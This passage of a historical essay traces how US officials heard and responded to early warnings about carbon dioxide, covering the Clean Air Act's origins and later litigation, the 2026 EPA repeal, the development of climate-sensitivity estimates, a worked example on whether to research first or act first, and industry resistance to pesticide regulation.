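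Newspapers covered the report widely, but often focused on topics other than climate. The Fargo *Forum* led its front page with the proposed taxes on pollution and junked cars. Other papers did report the climate warning, including a New Jersey paper that ran a story on 17 November headlined "Air Pollution is Menacing Earth's Climate". Anyone in Washington who wanted to know about the warning could easily have found it.

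### What reached Congress

The first substantial response came from the House of Representatives. In 1966 a subcommittee on science led by Emilio Daddario of Connecticut held a month of hearings on pollution technology. Its report, *Environmental Pollution: A Challenge to Science and Technology*, summarised the 1965 report, including the recommendation to measure carbon dioxide. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the subcommittee listed the build-up of the gas among disruptions "familiar to everyone". In a progress report the same year, it imagined a sea-level rise that would leave Seattle or San Diego "no longer on the map".

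Daddario wanted an early warning system for environmental damage, modelled on those for missiles. That December he told a national conference on air pollution that bad news about carbon dioxide in the next few years "might bring a crash program to install nuclear electric power". He had clearly thought about a solution, but he was waiting for the news, and in the meantime he proposed improving the warning.

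Several senators attended the same conference. Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin quoted a Cornell zoologist's testimony that carbon dioxide "is believed to have drastic effects on climate". Morris Neiburger, a meteorologist, said it might be necessary "to limit or eliminate the use of fossil fuels". Edmund Muskie of Maine also spoke. He chaired the Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution and would become the chief author of the 1970 Act. He did not mention carbon dioxide, but he said officials should be able to revise their standards to protect people against "unforeseen pollution hazards".

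Muskie's papers contain a good deal about carbon dioxide, including newsletters, conference programmes and articles. These show only that his office received them, but one letter is better evidence of what he himself knew. In October 1965, a month before the carbon dioxide report came out, Muskie wrote that he had read an article in *Science* in which James Dixon and James Lodge warned that a prolonged rise in the gas could change the global climate. He therefore knew of the problem early, and not only through the President's Science Advisory Committee.

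He heard of it again in October 1967, when the Commerce Department sent him a report on cars and air pollution. Its panel included men from Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the oil company Esso. The panel explained the greenhouse effect and said they were "surprised and disturbed" by how little anyone knew about atmospheric processes. They thought it unreasonable to delay action on pollution in general until there was conclusive evidence, but they asked for a research program on its effects on the weather.

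By 1968 the forecast of a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide was commonly cited. James Russell Wiggins, the American ambassador to the United Nations, used it that year in support of a world conference on the environment. In an article excerpted by Bunk, a history website, Oreskes counts more than 100 congressional hearings that examined carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect before the 1970 Act.

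That number is large enough to make "forgotten" hard to defend, but it does not measure how much attention carbon dioxide got at each hearing, or how that compared with the attention given to other kinds of pollution. Oreskes and colleagues searched for mentions of carbon dioxide, so their results leave out the far more numerous occasions when nobody raised it. They acknowledge that most writing on air pollution at the time was about cities and health.

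### The Nixon White House and the 1970 Act

In September 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, wrote a memo about carbon dioxide to John Ehrlichman, another senior aide. He said the level of the gas in the atmosphere would rise by 25 percent by 2000, which could warm the earth's surface by 7°F. That could raise the sea by 10 feet, which he suggested would mean the loss of New York and Washington.

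Moynihan passed on only the top of the range that Revelle's subpanel gave, seven degrees Fahrenheit (about 4°C), which the subpanel had thought probably too high. He admitted that the measurements were poor and that dust might cool the Earth instead. He proposed that the administration get involved, beginning with a worldwide monitoring system, perhaps through NATO. He mentioned giving up fossil fuels only in brackets, as an example of a "mammoth" countermeasure.

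Hubert Heffner, deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology, replied in January 1970. He had found "two classes of doom-sayers", one expecting dust to freeze the world and the other expecting rising seas to flood it. He said he would ask the Environmental Science Services Administration to look into the matter further. The warning had therefore reached the president's senior staff.

Other people around Nixon took the subject seriously. The poet Allen Ginsberg had talked about melting ice caps on a television chat show, and Senator Henry Jackson forwarded a complaint about him. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, replied with a summary of the latest science, explaining that the effects were uncertain but the greenhouse effect was real (Inside Climate News, *Memo to the Supreme Court*). In June 1970 a task force that included John Tukey, who had led the 1965 panel, told Nixon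 that air pollution's greatest consequences for human life were its effects on the climate.

The first annual report of the Council on Environmental Quality, which Congress had just created to advise the president, included a chapter on accidental changes in weather and climate. In July 1970 a draft reached the Nixon aide John Whitaker, who called the problem "particularly hairy". The council's chairman, Russell Train, told Muskie's subcommittee that particles and carbon dioxide "could have dramatic and long-term effects on the world's temperature". When Muskie presented his clean air bill to the Senate on 21 September, he warned that unchecked pollution would continue to "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes".

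Muskie probably meant carbon dioxide, among other things, given what he had read and heard, but he did not name it. Many scientists in 1970 also worried that particles would cool the Earth, and his words could equally refer to that.

The Act that Nixon signed in December ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by about 90 percent. It set no target for carbon dioxide, and the federal government did not limit carbon dioxide emissions from cars for another forty years. By 1970, then, several influential people knew of the warning, and a few were persuaded that the danger was serious. There is little sign that any of them was persuaded to make the country burn less fuel, and the 1965 report had not asked for that.

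### Keeling's measurements and the money for research

The subpanel did ask for measurements lasting several decades in its carbon dioxide appendix, and the government largely followed this advice. Keeling's record at Mauna Loa had nearly ended in 1964, when budget cuts interrupted it for about three months, but it then continued with federal money for the rest of his life. The Environmental Science Services Administration cited carbon dioxide monitoring at Mauna Loa when it justified its budget to Congress in 1969, and government scientists began a parallel series there in 1974. The world network that Moynihan proposed took longer to set up. He believed that in 1969 only the United States was doing any serious monitoring, from one or two stations.

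A research program took much longer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Comprehensive Plan for Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment* (1978) dates the department's interest to 1976, when a predecessor agency began to ask whether existing research was adequate. At a workshop in Miami Beach in March 1977, more than eleven years after Revelle's subpanel asked for deeper research, scientists agreed that in many areas the work was "at much too low a level to furnish timely answers". Nobody was in charge of the research either, in the United States or internationally.

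The department set up an office for the subject. Its goal was to predict the costs of rising carbon dioxide well enough "to permit policy decisions to be made" about fossil fuels. The plan estimated the extra money needed each year, on top of existing spending:

| Subject | At first, $ million | At full scale, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of carbon dioxide, including forests and soils | 0.75 | 4.75 |
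| Measurements in the air | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Uptake by the ocean | 0.46 | 8.50 |
| Response of plants, and models of the carbon cycle | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Climate models and past climates | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| Total | 2.11 | 16.02 |

These figures are estimates of need in 1977 dollars, not sums that Congress granted, and the planners called the larger ones educated guesses. They still allow a rough comparison with pesticides. The Johnson administration requested an extra $29 million for pesticide work in 1964, equal to nearly $60 million in 1977 dollars because prices had about doubled. The carbon dioxide plan would have started at less than a twentieth of that amount and reached a little over a quarter of it at full scale.

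The planners listed five questions, from how much carbon dioxide there would be to what anyone could do about it, and gave detailed programs only for the first two. They doubted that there would ever be an unequivocal prediction of catastrophe. They thought governments would cut fossil fuel use only once people believed that the harm from carbon dioxide outweighed the benefits of the fuel, and that agreement between countries would be very hard to reach. They therefore considered it worth studying how societies might cope. They dismissed the 1965 subpanel's favourite idea, controlling the climate, because attempts could go badly wrong and the ingenuity would be better applied to energy sources other than fossil fuels.

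Energy policy was meanwhile moving toward coal. President Carter's plan of April 1977 called for raising coal production by about two-thirds by 1985. That July his science adviser, Frank Press, sent him a memo on fossil carbon dioxide and the possibility of catastrophic climate change. James Schlesinger, soon to be the first secretary of energy, advised Carter that the policy implications were still too uncertain for a presidential initiative. Congress had also heard the warning by 1980 but did not let it affect its other plans. The Energy Security Act, passed that June, ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study carbon dioxide, and it also created a corporation to subsidise synthetic fuels, including fuels made from coal, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil does.

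### The argument about the Clean Air Act

Whether Congress heard the warning by 1970 matters now because it bears on what the Clean Air Act allows. The Act lets the government regulate air pollution that endangers public health or "welfare", and it defines effects on welfare to include effects on "weather" and "climate". From this one can build an argument, which goes further in places than Oreskes and colleagues do themselves:

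1. By 1970 scientists had good reason to think that carbon dioxide from fuel could change the climate.
2. The people who wrote the Act knew this.
3. They wrote "weather" and "climate" into the definition of welfare.
4. By "climate" they meant, or at least included, the climate of the whole Earth.
5. So Congress meant the Act to cover carbon dioxide.

The first step is sound if the claim is only that carbon dioxide "could" change the climate. Oreskes and colleagues sometimes go further, writing that scientists had established that the gas "almost certainly would" do so eventually. Keeling was more guarded in 1969. He said no atmospheric scientist doubted that a large enough change in carbon dioxide would change the climate, but that scientists held "widely divergent views concerning a possible peril".

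The second step is well supported for the people who mattered most. Muskie had read about carbon dioxide, and Jennings Randolph, who chaired the full Senate committee that produced the bill, spoke about it at length in December 1969. The evidence is weaker for the hundreds of other members who voted. Oreskes and colleagues have left the debates in Congress to a second article. But they point out that the legal scholar Richard Revesz had already studied many of those materials and concluded that members were aware of the danger.

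Nobody disputes the third step, because the words are in the Act. For the fourth, Oreskes and colleagues cite House hearings from 1967, in which speakers used "climate" for the Earth's climate and "microclimate" or the plural "climates" for something local. Usage was not fixed, since a budget document from the Environmental Science Services Administration mentions "both global and local climates". But the argument requires only that the word was broad enough to include global effects, which it was, even if it also included local ones.

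The last step is doubtful, because knowing about a gas is different from deciding to regulate it. Lawyers on the other side can use the same history to argue that if Muskie and Randolph knew about carbon dioxide and named three other gases from car exhaust, perhaps they left it out on purpose. Many experts of the time would not have called it a pollutant. In 1969 the American Chemical Society wrote that carbon dioxide "is not commonly regarded as an air pollutant", and that the only way to control it was to replace combustion with another source of energy. In a standard 1968 textbook, Elmer Robinson found it ironic that air pollution investigators usually ignored the gas. He wanted them to change their minds, which suggests that most had not yet done so.

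The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that Congress gave officials broad power over pollution that affects the climate and left them to decide, as knowledge grew, which substances qualified. Muskie asked for something close to this in 1966 when he spoke of unforeseen hazards. On this reading, officials could regulate carbon dioxide even if Congress had not already decided that they should.

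Even this does not settle how the government may regulate the gas. Parts of the Act suit local pollution much better. For example, states must bring the air within their borders up to national standards, but no state could do this for carbon dioxide because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere.

### From *Massachusetts v. EPA* to the repeal of 2026

The Supreme Court first took up the question in 2007 in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, after the EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and twelve states and others sued. The Court held, five to four, that the gases fit the Clean Air Act's "capacious" definition of an air pollutant. The majority did not think Congress had known about global warming in 1970, when "the study of climate change was in its infancy", but reasoned that Congress had used broad language to keep the Act from becoming obsolete. The states therefore won without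 the history that Oreskes and colleagues later assembled.

Oreskes and colleagues call the "infancy" remark misleading. They suggest that Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, may have taken it from the Council on Environmental Quality's 1970 report, which used the word to describe deliberate weather modification. They concede that climate modelling was in its infancy in 1970, which makes the remark roughly accurate for forecasts, though wrong about the basic science.

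In 2009 the EPA issued its endangerment finding, a formal judgment that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. The agency then limited emissions from cars and later from power plants. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding in 2012. Two years later the Supreme Court narrowed the EPA's power somewhat, ruling that a gas that meets the Clean Air Act's general definition of an air pollutant need not count as one in every program under the Act.

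*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a 2015 plan that would have moved electricity generation from coal toward cleaner sources. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA base limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the Court held that this wording did not clearly authorise a shift across the whole industry. It applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of "vast economic and political significance". Chief Justice John Roberts appealed to "a practical understanding of legislative intent". Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, accepted that Congress could not have known about climate change in 1970, and argued that Congress writes broad laws because it cannot foresee every problem.

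Oreskes and colleagues think both sides neglected the history. Their evidence answers one suspicion behind the doctrine, that an agency has found in an old law a huge power nobody could have imagined when it was passed. Participants in the 1960s debates said openly that controlling carbon dioxide might mean nuclear power or electric cars. But the doctrine requires clear wording, and Oreskes and colleagues agree that the Act contains no specific authority for a carbon dioxide trading scheme. Michael Burger, a climate lawyer at Columbia, told Inside Climate News that there was "a big question mark" over how much weight the Court would give to actual history.

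The history became more relevant on 12 February 2026, when the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, point out that the agency did not attack the science. According to the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the Clean Air Act gives the agency no authority to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change, and the agency dropped the other grounds it had proposed. In a fact sheet issued with the rule, the EPA states that "Congress never intended" such rules for cars and trucks.

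The EPA reaches this result without defying the 2007 decision by distinguishing between an "air pollutant", which the Court defined, and "air pollution", which it says the Court did not. In its history of the 2009 finding, the EPA faults the earlier administration for treating the two terms alike. It also notes that in 2008 the agency itself had described the Act as written for regional pollutants with direct effects on health. If "air pollution" means only that, the word "climate" in the definition of welfare must refer to local effects, such as changes to a city's weather. The hearings and speeches of the 1960s are good evidence against this narrow reading. So is the timing of the EPA's current test, which is whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. Congress adopted that wording in 1977, when scientists and officials knew much more about carbon dioxide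 than they had in 1970.

The agency's second ground is that vehicle standards are futile because they cannot materially affect the world's climate. In 2009 it had put American vehicles' share of global greenhouse gas emissions at 4.3 percent and argued that if every source of that size were excused, no one would be responsible. The 1965 panel had seen the same difficulty, and its main text described the coming changes in climate as "not controllable" through local or even national efforts.

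Chemnick (2026) reports in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that Massachusetts, California and other states challenged the withdrawal on 19 March 2026, and that environmental and health groups have also objected to the procedure the EPA followed. In mid-August, the blog Watts Up With That?, which supports the repeal, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that the appeals court had not yet set a timetable for the main arguments. The case was still pending on 19 November, according to Jones (2026) in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*.

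The EPA has since extended the argument to power plants. On 14 September it repealed the carbon limits adopted in 2024 and proposed to remove all the remaining greenhouse gas standards for the industry, arguing that the relevant section of the Act does not authorise them. *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (Jones, 2026) reports that states, cities and health groups have sued over the repeal. The proposal was open for public comment until 2 November.

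## The view that waiting for better climate evidence was reasonable

Even if officials heard the warning about carbon dioxide, they may have had a good reason not to act on it. In 1965 Revelle's subpanel did not feel able to make "a useful prediction" of the effects on climate. It asked for research rather than cuts in fuel use, and hoped for usable models within two or three years. On this view, a government that paid for research and waited for the results was following its scientists' advice.

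How good this defence is depends on what the research found, and on how much harm the waiting did in the meantime.

### From a column of air to a model of the globe

The first result came on schedule in 1967, when Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a calculation from the government laboratory directed by Joseph Smagorinsky, a member of Revelle's subpanel. Their model was a single column of air representing the average of the whole atmosphere. The computer calculated how much heat the air at each height absorbed and gave off as radiation. Wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometre of height, the computer mixed the air, as rising warm air does in reality. It repeated these steps until the column gave off as much energy to space as it took in from the sun.

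Manabe and Wetherald then doubled the carbon dioxide in their model from 300 to 600 ppm. The surface warmed by 2.4°C if the relative humidity stayed the same, and by 1.3°C if the amount of water vapour stayed the same. The larger figure implies about 0.8°C for a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide, a fifth of the 4°C the subpanel had derived from Fritz Möller's paper. Möller had balanced the heat at the ground alone. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982) explains that such calculations can mislead because the ground and the air above it exchange heat so readily that the warming depends on the energy balance of both together.

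The subpanel had also hoped for a model of the whole moving atmosphere. This took much longer, and Manabe and Wetherald did not publish results from one until 1975.

By 1971 some scientists were unsure whether the Earth would warm or cool. That year S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider of NASA calculated that four times as many particles in the air could cool the Earth by 3.5°C, perhaps enough to start an ice age, while doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by only 0.8°C. Schneider later concluded that they had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck counted 44 papers from 1965 to 1979 that pointed to warming and 7 that pointed to cooling. An official could reasonably have been confused in 1971, but the confusion had cleared by the end of the decade.

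Revelle chaired the next major study, the National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977). His panel noted that particles stay in the air for only weeks, whereas the effects of a century of burning fossil fuels would take a millennium to fade. Particles therefore could not hide the warming for long unless people kept emitting more of them.

The 1977 panel relied on the 1975 model, in which each doubling of carbon dioxide warmed the lower atmosphere by 2 to 3°C and the poles by three or four times as much. The panel thought the concentration might peak between 2150 and 2200 at four to eight times the pre-industrial level. That is two or three doublings, which would mean 4 to 9°C of warming in the model. The panel wrote of "more than 6°C".

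The panel also argued against waiting for proof. If governments put off the decision until people felt the change, "the die will already have been cast". New energy sources would also take decades to develop. Most of the panel's recommendations in 1977 were still for research, but it also wanted energy conservation measures studied and then promptly put into effect.

### The Charney report

In July 1979 President Carter proposed an $88 billion plan to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. That year JASON, a group of scientists who mostly advise on defence, produced a study of carbon dioxide. The group expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to bring 2 to 3°C of warming but concluded that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". The study's lead author, Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist who had been a member of PSAC in 1965, nevertheless argued in the *Washington Post*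 that subsidising synthetic fuels would be a mistake. The two positions are consistent, because it can be too soon both to give up coal and to build an industry that would burn more of it.

The article caught the attention of Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had held the pesticide hearings in 1963, and he asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The meteorologist Jule Charney gathered nine scientists, who compared five runs of global models by Manabe and by James Hansen of NASA. The academy's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. The scientists had tried but "been unable to find" any neglected effect that would make the warming negligible. They thought the ocean might delay it by several decades, and they left the social consequences to others.

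The delay in warming offered limited reassurance, because by the time scientists could confirm the warming from temperature records, more would already be on its way. According to the 1982 assessment, the wind-stirred surface of the sea adjusts in two or three years, but the top 500 metres take 20 to 30. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, warned in the foreword to the Charney report that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

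The 1982 panel, led by Smagorinsky, found no reason to revise Charney's conclusions substantially. It examined two studies that predicted far less warming and judged them flawed, although their authors read the draft and remained "unconvinced".

### Schelling, Nierenberg and *Changing Climate*

The best arguments for patience came from people who accepted most of this science. In the spring of 1980, the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling led a small group that wrote to the Academy about the social side of the problem. The group included Revelle and Smagorinsky, two of the five people who wrote the 1965 appendix. It expected very divisive policy questions and thought nobody knew enough to answer most of them. The group wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

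Schelling also thought that societies often change faster than the climate, and that countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer. Tol (2026), in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling*, defends this view with the example of Bangladesh, where early warnings and storm shelters cut the death toll of a major storm or flood from hundreds of thousands to hundreds. Costly cuts in fuel use could therefore cause harm themselves if they slowed growth in poor countries. But the shelters did not protect homes and crops, and Tol acknowledges that some economists expect growth to make societies more vulnerable.

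Congress had meanwhile ordered a full study, which the physicist William Nierenberg chaired. The result was the National Academy of Sciences' *Changing Climate* (1983), nearly 500 pages long. Several of its chapters moved the danger further off:

- William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected carbon dioxide to reach 600 ppm around 2070. The usual method, which assumed that fuel use would grow by 4.3 percent a year, gave 2035.
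- Revelle forecast that the sea would rise by about 70 centimetres in a century. Earlier studies had estimated 144 to 217.
- A group under Gunter Weller found that the temperature record did not yet confirm any warming from carbon dioxide, and that it fitted the lower part of Charney's range best if the pre-industrial concentration had been well below 300 ppm.

Weller's inference holds only if nothing else was cooling the Earth, and scientists later concluded that particles had been cooling it. Nordhaus and Yohe's forecast has proved more accurate.

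Nierenberg summed up the committee's attitude as concern but not panic. He wrote that, despite the uncertainty, problems of this kind could be "so important that they should not be avoided or ignored until the fog lifts". The committee wanted much more research, including on alternative fuels, and suggested that other greenhouse gases might be easier to control first. It recommended no early change in the use of fossil fuels.

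| Year | Work | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Advice on fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Manabe and Wetherald | 2.4°C | None |
| 1977 | *Energy and Climate* | 2–3°C | Research, with prompt conservation |
| 1979 | JASON | 2–3°C | No far-reaching action yet |
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| 1983 | *Changing Climate* | 1.5–4.5°C, more probably the lower end | Research, with no early change |

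The estimate barely changed in sixteen years. The research had some value because it made scientists much surer of a number they already had, but anyone who waited in the hope that the problem would turn out to be tiny was disappointed.

The government was also less eager to gather evidence than this defence requires. Nierenberg's committee suspended most of its work for the better part of a year because most of its money arrived late. The CO2 Newsletter reported that the committee's budget, originally somewhere between $730,000 and $1.25 million, had shrunk to $600,000.

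### When research first beats acting first

Nordhaus and Yohe argued that policymakers need the likelihood of each possible future, because planning for a single best guess limits their options. A small example with invented numbers shows how likelihoods affect the decision to wait.

Let acting now cost 100. The chance that the hazard is real is 50 percent. Ten years of research cost 5 and settle the matter for certain. If the hazard is real, the government then acts, at the same cost of 100, but the decade of delay has added some damage. If it is not real, the government saves the 100. (Assume that never acting against a real hazard would be worse still.)

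The expected cost of doing research first is 5 + 0.5 × (100 + damage from delay). The damage from delay depends heavily on how long the pollutant lasts. Suppose one decade's emissions cause 10 units of damage in each decade they persist.

| | Pollutant gone within the decade | Pollutant that stays for ten decades |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a decade's delay, if the hazard is real | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of acting first | 100 | 100 |
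| Expected cost of research first | 60 | 105 |
| Chance of a real hazard above which acting first is cheaper | 86 percent | 47.5 percent |

Researching first is clearly better for the short-lived pollutant. Acting first is slightly better for the one that accumulates, even though the hazard is no more likely and each decade's damage is the same. The last row comes from the general rule that researching first is cheaper when the chance of a real hazard is below (C − R) ÷ (C + D), where C is the cost of acting, R the cost of research and D the damage from delay.

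This version favors research by assuming it will settle the question, which real research may not do. If the government acts anyway when the results are unclear, waiting to act on the short-lived pollutant is worthwhile only if the research has more than a one-in-five chance of giving an answer. For the lasting pollutant, waiting isn't worthwhile even if an answer is certain.

The example, however, counts damage a century away as heavily as damage today, and many economists would discount the later damage. At 3 percent a year, the lasting damage shrinks from 100 to about 37, and a cost of 100 put off for ten years shrinks to about 74. Research first then costs about 61 and is much cheaper than acting first, which becomes the cheaper choice only if the chance of a real hazard exceeds about 85 percent. Much of the disagreement about waiting is about how much weight to give people who are not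 yet born.

Spending can be as irreversible as carbon dioxide emissions. A country that builds hundreds of reactors against a hazard that turns out not to exist cannot get the money back, which is why the example treats the whole 100 as lost. Tol cites several economists who found that irreversibility, combined with uncertainty and learning, changes the best path for emissions. Irreversibility alone does not show that governments should cut emissions early.

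### When the uncertainty stopped being a good reason

In 1965 the case for waiting was strong. The subpanel's estimates of the warming covered a very wide range, the Earth had been cooling slightly, and a better model seemed likely soon. In the early 1970s the dispute over particles was another reason to be cautious about large and expensive measures.

The Charney report changed this. If it raised the chance of a real hazard to 90 percent, acting first would be better in the example for both pollutants. With discounting, acting first would still be slightly better for the lasting pollutant (100 against about 105), but not for the short-lived one. However, "real" in the example means harmful enough to be worth preventing, and Charney's panel had not studied the harm. After 1979 the serious uncertainties were how fast the warming would come, whom it would hurt and what could replace coal. These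 were still good reasons to hesitate over a rapid, forced switch to other fuels, but poor reasons to subsidise a new industry that would emit more carbon dioxide or to neglect research on alternatives.

The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that a scientific consensus for action was emerging by 1980, and that William Nierenberg played down the physical scientists' concerns in favour of the economists'. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, reject both claims. They are William Nierenberg's son, daughter and son-in-law, so they have a reason to defend him, but they quote extensively from minutes and letters. They show that the JASON and Charney reports did not call for policy changes, and that Weller's group had reached the conclusion about low warming that Oreskes and her colleagues thought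 Nierenberg had inserted.

They also point to the Environmental Protection Agency's October 1983 report, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, which was much more alarming and still proposed no early cuts. The report calculated that a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would reduce the warming by 2100 from about 5°C to 3.5°C, but judged the ban economically and politically infeasible. Nierenberg and colleagues are probably right that no consensus for cutting fossil fuel use existed by 1983. That makes the government's inaction easier to excuse, though it doesn't show that the experts' advice was right.

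Almost everyone agrees that governments should have begun planning by a later date. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) treats 1988 as the turning point for climate science and policy. A few scientists still dispute how serious the problem is. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, describes a 2025 Department of Energy report in which five contrarian scientists accepted that the world is warming but questioned the causes and consequences. In September 2025, a sixteen-member National Academies committee defended the mainstream view.

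### Cheap steps and "reasonable doubt"

The example so far compares only full action and none, but governments could also have taken small steps while they learned. Suppose a modest programme costs 10 and prevents 40 percent of the damage from delay. For the lasting pollutant, combining this programme with research has an expected cost of 95, less than either acting fully at once (100) or research alone (105). For the short-lived pollutant, the combination has an expected cost of 68, more than research alone (60). Cheap early steps therefore make most sense for a pollutant that accumulates.

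Several such steps were available, including the conservation that the 1977 panel wanted. Congress could also have dropped the synthetic fuel program, as MacDonald and the ecologist George Woodwell urged. The Department of Energy had estimated that producing one to two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day would add only about 1 percent to the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Woodwell replied that the small size of the increase did not justify making the problem worse.

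Defenders of waiting can answer that some of these steps happened anyway. High oil prices encouraged conservation, and the synthetic fuel program was dead by the time *Changing Climate* appeared. Larger steps were much harder. The main alternative to coal was nuclear power, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had badly damaged its prospects. Alvin Weinberg, who reviewed the draft of *Changing Climate*, begged the committee to endorse nuclear power alongside conservation. The report did not discuss nuclear power directly, though Nierenberg and Revelle both favoured it.

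Another complaint is that PSAC applied a double standard. In 1963 its pesticide panel wanted officials to restrict a chemical on "reasonable doubt" of its safety, and the evidence about carbon dioxide easily met that test by 1979. Under the rule above, the two cases might differ because of the cost of acting. If acting costs 20 instead of 100, the chance of harm needed to justify acting first on the lasting pollutant falls from 47.5 percent to 12.5 percent. Farmers could often replace one pesticide with another at modest cost, while the 1977 panel found no energy source that could yet replace fossil fuels everywhere. This is a good reply, but it also means that cheaper substitutes would have made early action easier to justify, so a government that took the doubt seriously should have spent heavily on developing them.

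### The fear of sounding alarmist

The defence of waiting also depends on the scientists having given their honest view of the danger. *Raising the Alarm* (Henderson, 2014) describes a group of leading American scientists who saw themselves as a sensible middle between environmentalists who prophesied doom and industries that dismissed every concern. They believed that science would lose the public's trust if scientists campaigned for policies or predicted catastrophe. The group included Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, and Philip Handler, the Academy's president, who had sat on PSAC in 1965. Philip Abelson, another member, served on the board that oversaw the 1982 assessment.

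Press acted on this belief in April 1980, when he read a draft on carbon dioxide by the Council on Environmental Quality and told its chairman that it was a "serious disservice to the public" to raise widespread concern about hazards "so speculative and uncertain". The council revised the draft and published it in January 1981, seven months after Carter had signed the synthetic fuel program into law.

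It is harder to show that the same fear distorted the Academy's science. Nierenberg and colleagues report that most reviewers of *Changing Climate* found it well balanced, and that one complained it had missed a chance to calm people down. The report's projections were also closer to the 2007 scientific consensus than the Environmental Protection Agency's. Caution had more effect on the policy advice. In March 1982 the members agreed that talk of mitigation was premature. When one worried that Schelling's chapter would raise more questions in Congress than it answered, the others reassured him that the chapter would make no recommendations.

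## The view that industry and its allies in government blocked action

One explanation is that companies with sales to protect, and officials who worked closely with them, kept the government from acting on the evidence it already had. This conflicts with the case for waiting, which is based on the assumption that the government was weighing the evidence fairly and needed more of it.

In a hypothetical case, a ban would cost ten chemical companies $10 million each and be worth $1 to each of 200 million people, for a net gain of $100 million to the country. Each company could sensibly spend millions to stop the ban, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to gain $1. The companies also have a trade association that can start work immediately, and the 200 million people have no similar organization. Lobbying can therefore defeat a rule that would do more good than harm.

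The imbalance is worse when one department both promotes and regulates a product. Its staff deal constantly with the product's makers and users but seldom meet the people it harms. The same staff write much of the advice that reaches the president.

Industry obstruction can explain a particular delay only if somebody proposed a rule and companies or their allies worked against it. Both happened early with pesticides, but hardly anyone proposed a rule on carbon dioxide for many years.

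### The Department of Agriculture and the panel

The Department of Agriculture defended DDT long before *Silent Spring*. History News Network's *The History of DDT Shows Government Agencies Have Responsibility for Today's Skepticism* describes how Lester Petrie, who ran Georgia's industrial hygiene division in the late 1940s, collected reports of pesticide poisonings, most of them of crop-dusting pilots, and asked the FDA about the dangers of DDT. The agency sent a form letter and a joint statement by several federal bodies, including the Department of Agriculture. According to the statement, recent news had "misled and alarmed the public", and any harm from DDT came from errors in its use. Petrie also asked manufacturers to add tracers to their products so that health officers could tell which product had poisoned someone. Monsanto's medical director replied that this would cost too much.

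The FDA and the Public Health Service had also joined in the statement, and neither had the job of promoting farming, so the Department of Agriculture's double role can't fully explain official faith in DDT. The chemical had recently protected American troops from malaria, and many officials sincerely admired it.

In 1962 a panel of federal officials began the government's inquiry into pesticides. Responsibility then moved to PSAC, apparently because Kennedy was concerned, according to a note in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*. The change probably mattered a good deal, because the existing board of officials that reviewed federal spraying had never recommended stopping a program.

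One member of PSAC's panel said that the Department of Agriculture's representatives treated pesticide use as "an all-or-nothing proposition". This position suited the department, because the panel agreed that pesticides had prevented hunger and malaria, and giving them all up would have been hard to defend. The panel wanted to know whether particular chemicals were worth using for particular jobs, but the department's representatives would not discuss that.

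One such dispute was over the Norfolk spraying, which the department carried out with dieldrin despite the panel's objections. Primack and von Hippel suspect that this dispute prompted two pointed passages in the pesticide report, one urging officials to accept controlling insects instead of eradicating them and the other asking that federal programs be "models of correct practice". The published report kept these criticisms and the goal of eliminating persistent pesticides, so any attempt by the department to soften the draft had little effect.

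The department delayed action more effectively after the report was published. It kept its power over registration for another seven years and used it sparingly against DDT. The EPA then took over, ending the double role, and banned DDT within two years. This fits the explanation well but not perfectly, because the new agency also needed pressure from the courts.

### The campaign against Carson

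The chemical companies began their campaign against Carson's book before it went on sale, as *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring* (Krupke, Prasad and Anelli, 2007) describes in detail. Velsicol, the only maker of chlordane and heptachlor, threatened to sue *The New Yorker*. It also hinted to Carson's publisher, Houghton Mifflin, that she might be part of a Cold War plot to cut the West's food supply to the level of the communist countries. When the National Audubon Society considered printing extracts, Velsicol advised it to think of the wives and children its staff had to feed. Few companies had more to lose, since PSAC's panel would soon name both chlordane and heptachlor among the seven chemicals whose safety data most needed review.

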